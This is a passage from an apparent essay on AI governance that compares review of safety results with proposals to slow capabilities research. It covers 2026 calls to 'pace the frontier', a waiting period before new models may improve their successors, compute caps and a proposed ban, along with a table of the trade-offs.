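For research with fast feedback, a 28-day approval takes up most of the total time, but it should be easier to shorten because software can do much of the checking. Reviewers will need longer when feedback is slow, but the research also takes longer, and adding 28 days to a year-long project lengthens it by less than 8%. Errors that reviewers miss in such a project could also go unnoticed for a long time. The case for slow review is therefore strongest for slow-feedback research, which it delays least in proportion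 to the project's length.

### Slowing capabilities research as well

Another answer is to give safety research time by slowing capabilities research. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to experts, a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

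By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted companies to start improving capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Developers would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

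Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning powerful ones. On this view, some capabilities progress helps safety research by giving researchers better models to study. Delaying capabilities for as long as possible therefore isn't always best for safety, and extra time is most useful once models show the problems researchers need to fix.

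Other proposals would slow different parts of AI development. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. thezvi favoured moving resources into safety work even if this slowed capabilities progress a little, and requiring developers to pause training if they couldn't pass safety tests.

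In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Johnson reports that Amodei was open to limiting computing power for AI research and development, but was more enthusiastic about blocking training and deployment until safeguards caught up, because that rewards companies for making their technology safer.

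| Rule | Effect on capabilities research | Effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for safety results only | None | Results wait for reviewers |
| Approval for each training run | Results wait | Results wait equally long |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Slower | Slower too, unless exempt |
| Waiting period before a new model may improve its successors | Has to use older models for longer | Can apparently use the new model at once |
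| Keeping new capabilities from the public | Continues inside the company | More time before release |
| Moving staff and computing power to safety | Probably slower | Faster |

The waiting period is almost the reverse of a gate on safety results. As The Straits Times describes it, the rule restricts only capabilities work, so safety researchers would seem to get a head start with each new model. It also reverses the incentive to relabel projects, because a capabilities team could call its project safety research to get the new model early. A developer with both rules would have to check for mislabeling in both directions, or write both rules in terms of what people do with a result.

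Keeping a model from the public would do less to help safety research catch up. The company could still use the model internally to develop a more capable successor, so by the time safety researchers had dealt with the first model, the successor might be ready.

There is little evidence on how much safety work a slowdown produces. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That count is the company's own, and it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many would have been fixed without the delay. The work also concerned the security of Anthropic's systems rather than research on whether its models are honest.

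Some critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Under a ban, a delayed safety method would not arrive too late for the next superintelligent model, because nobody could legally build one. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Under his plan, a developer that gated its safety results would still have to keep capabilities research from getting ahead during the review.
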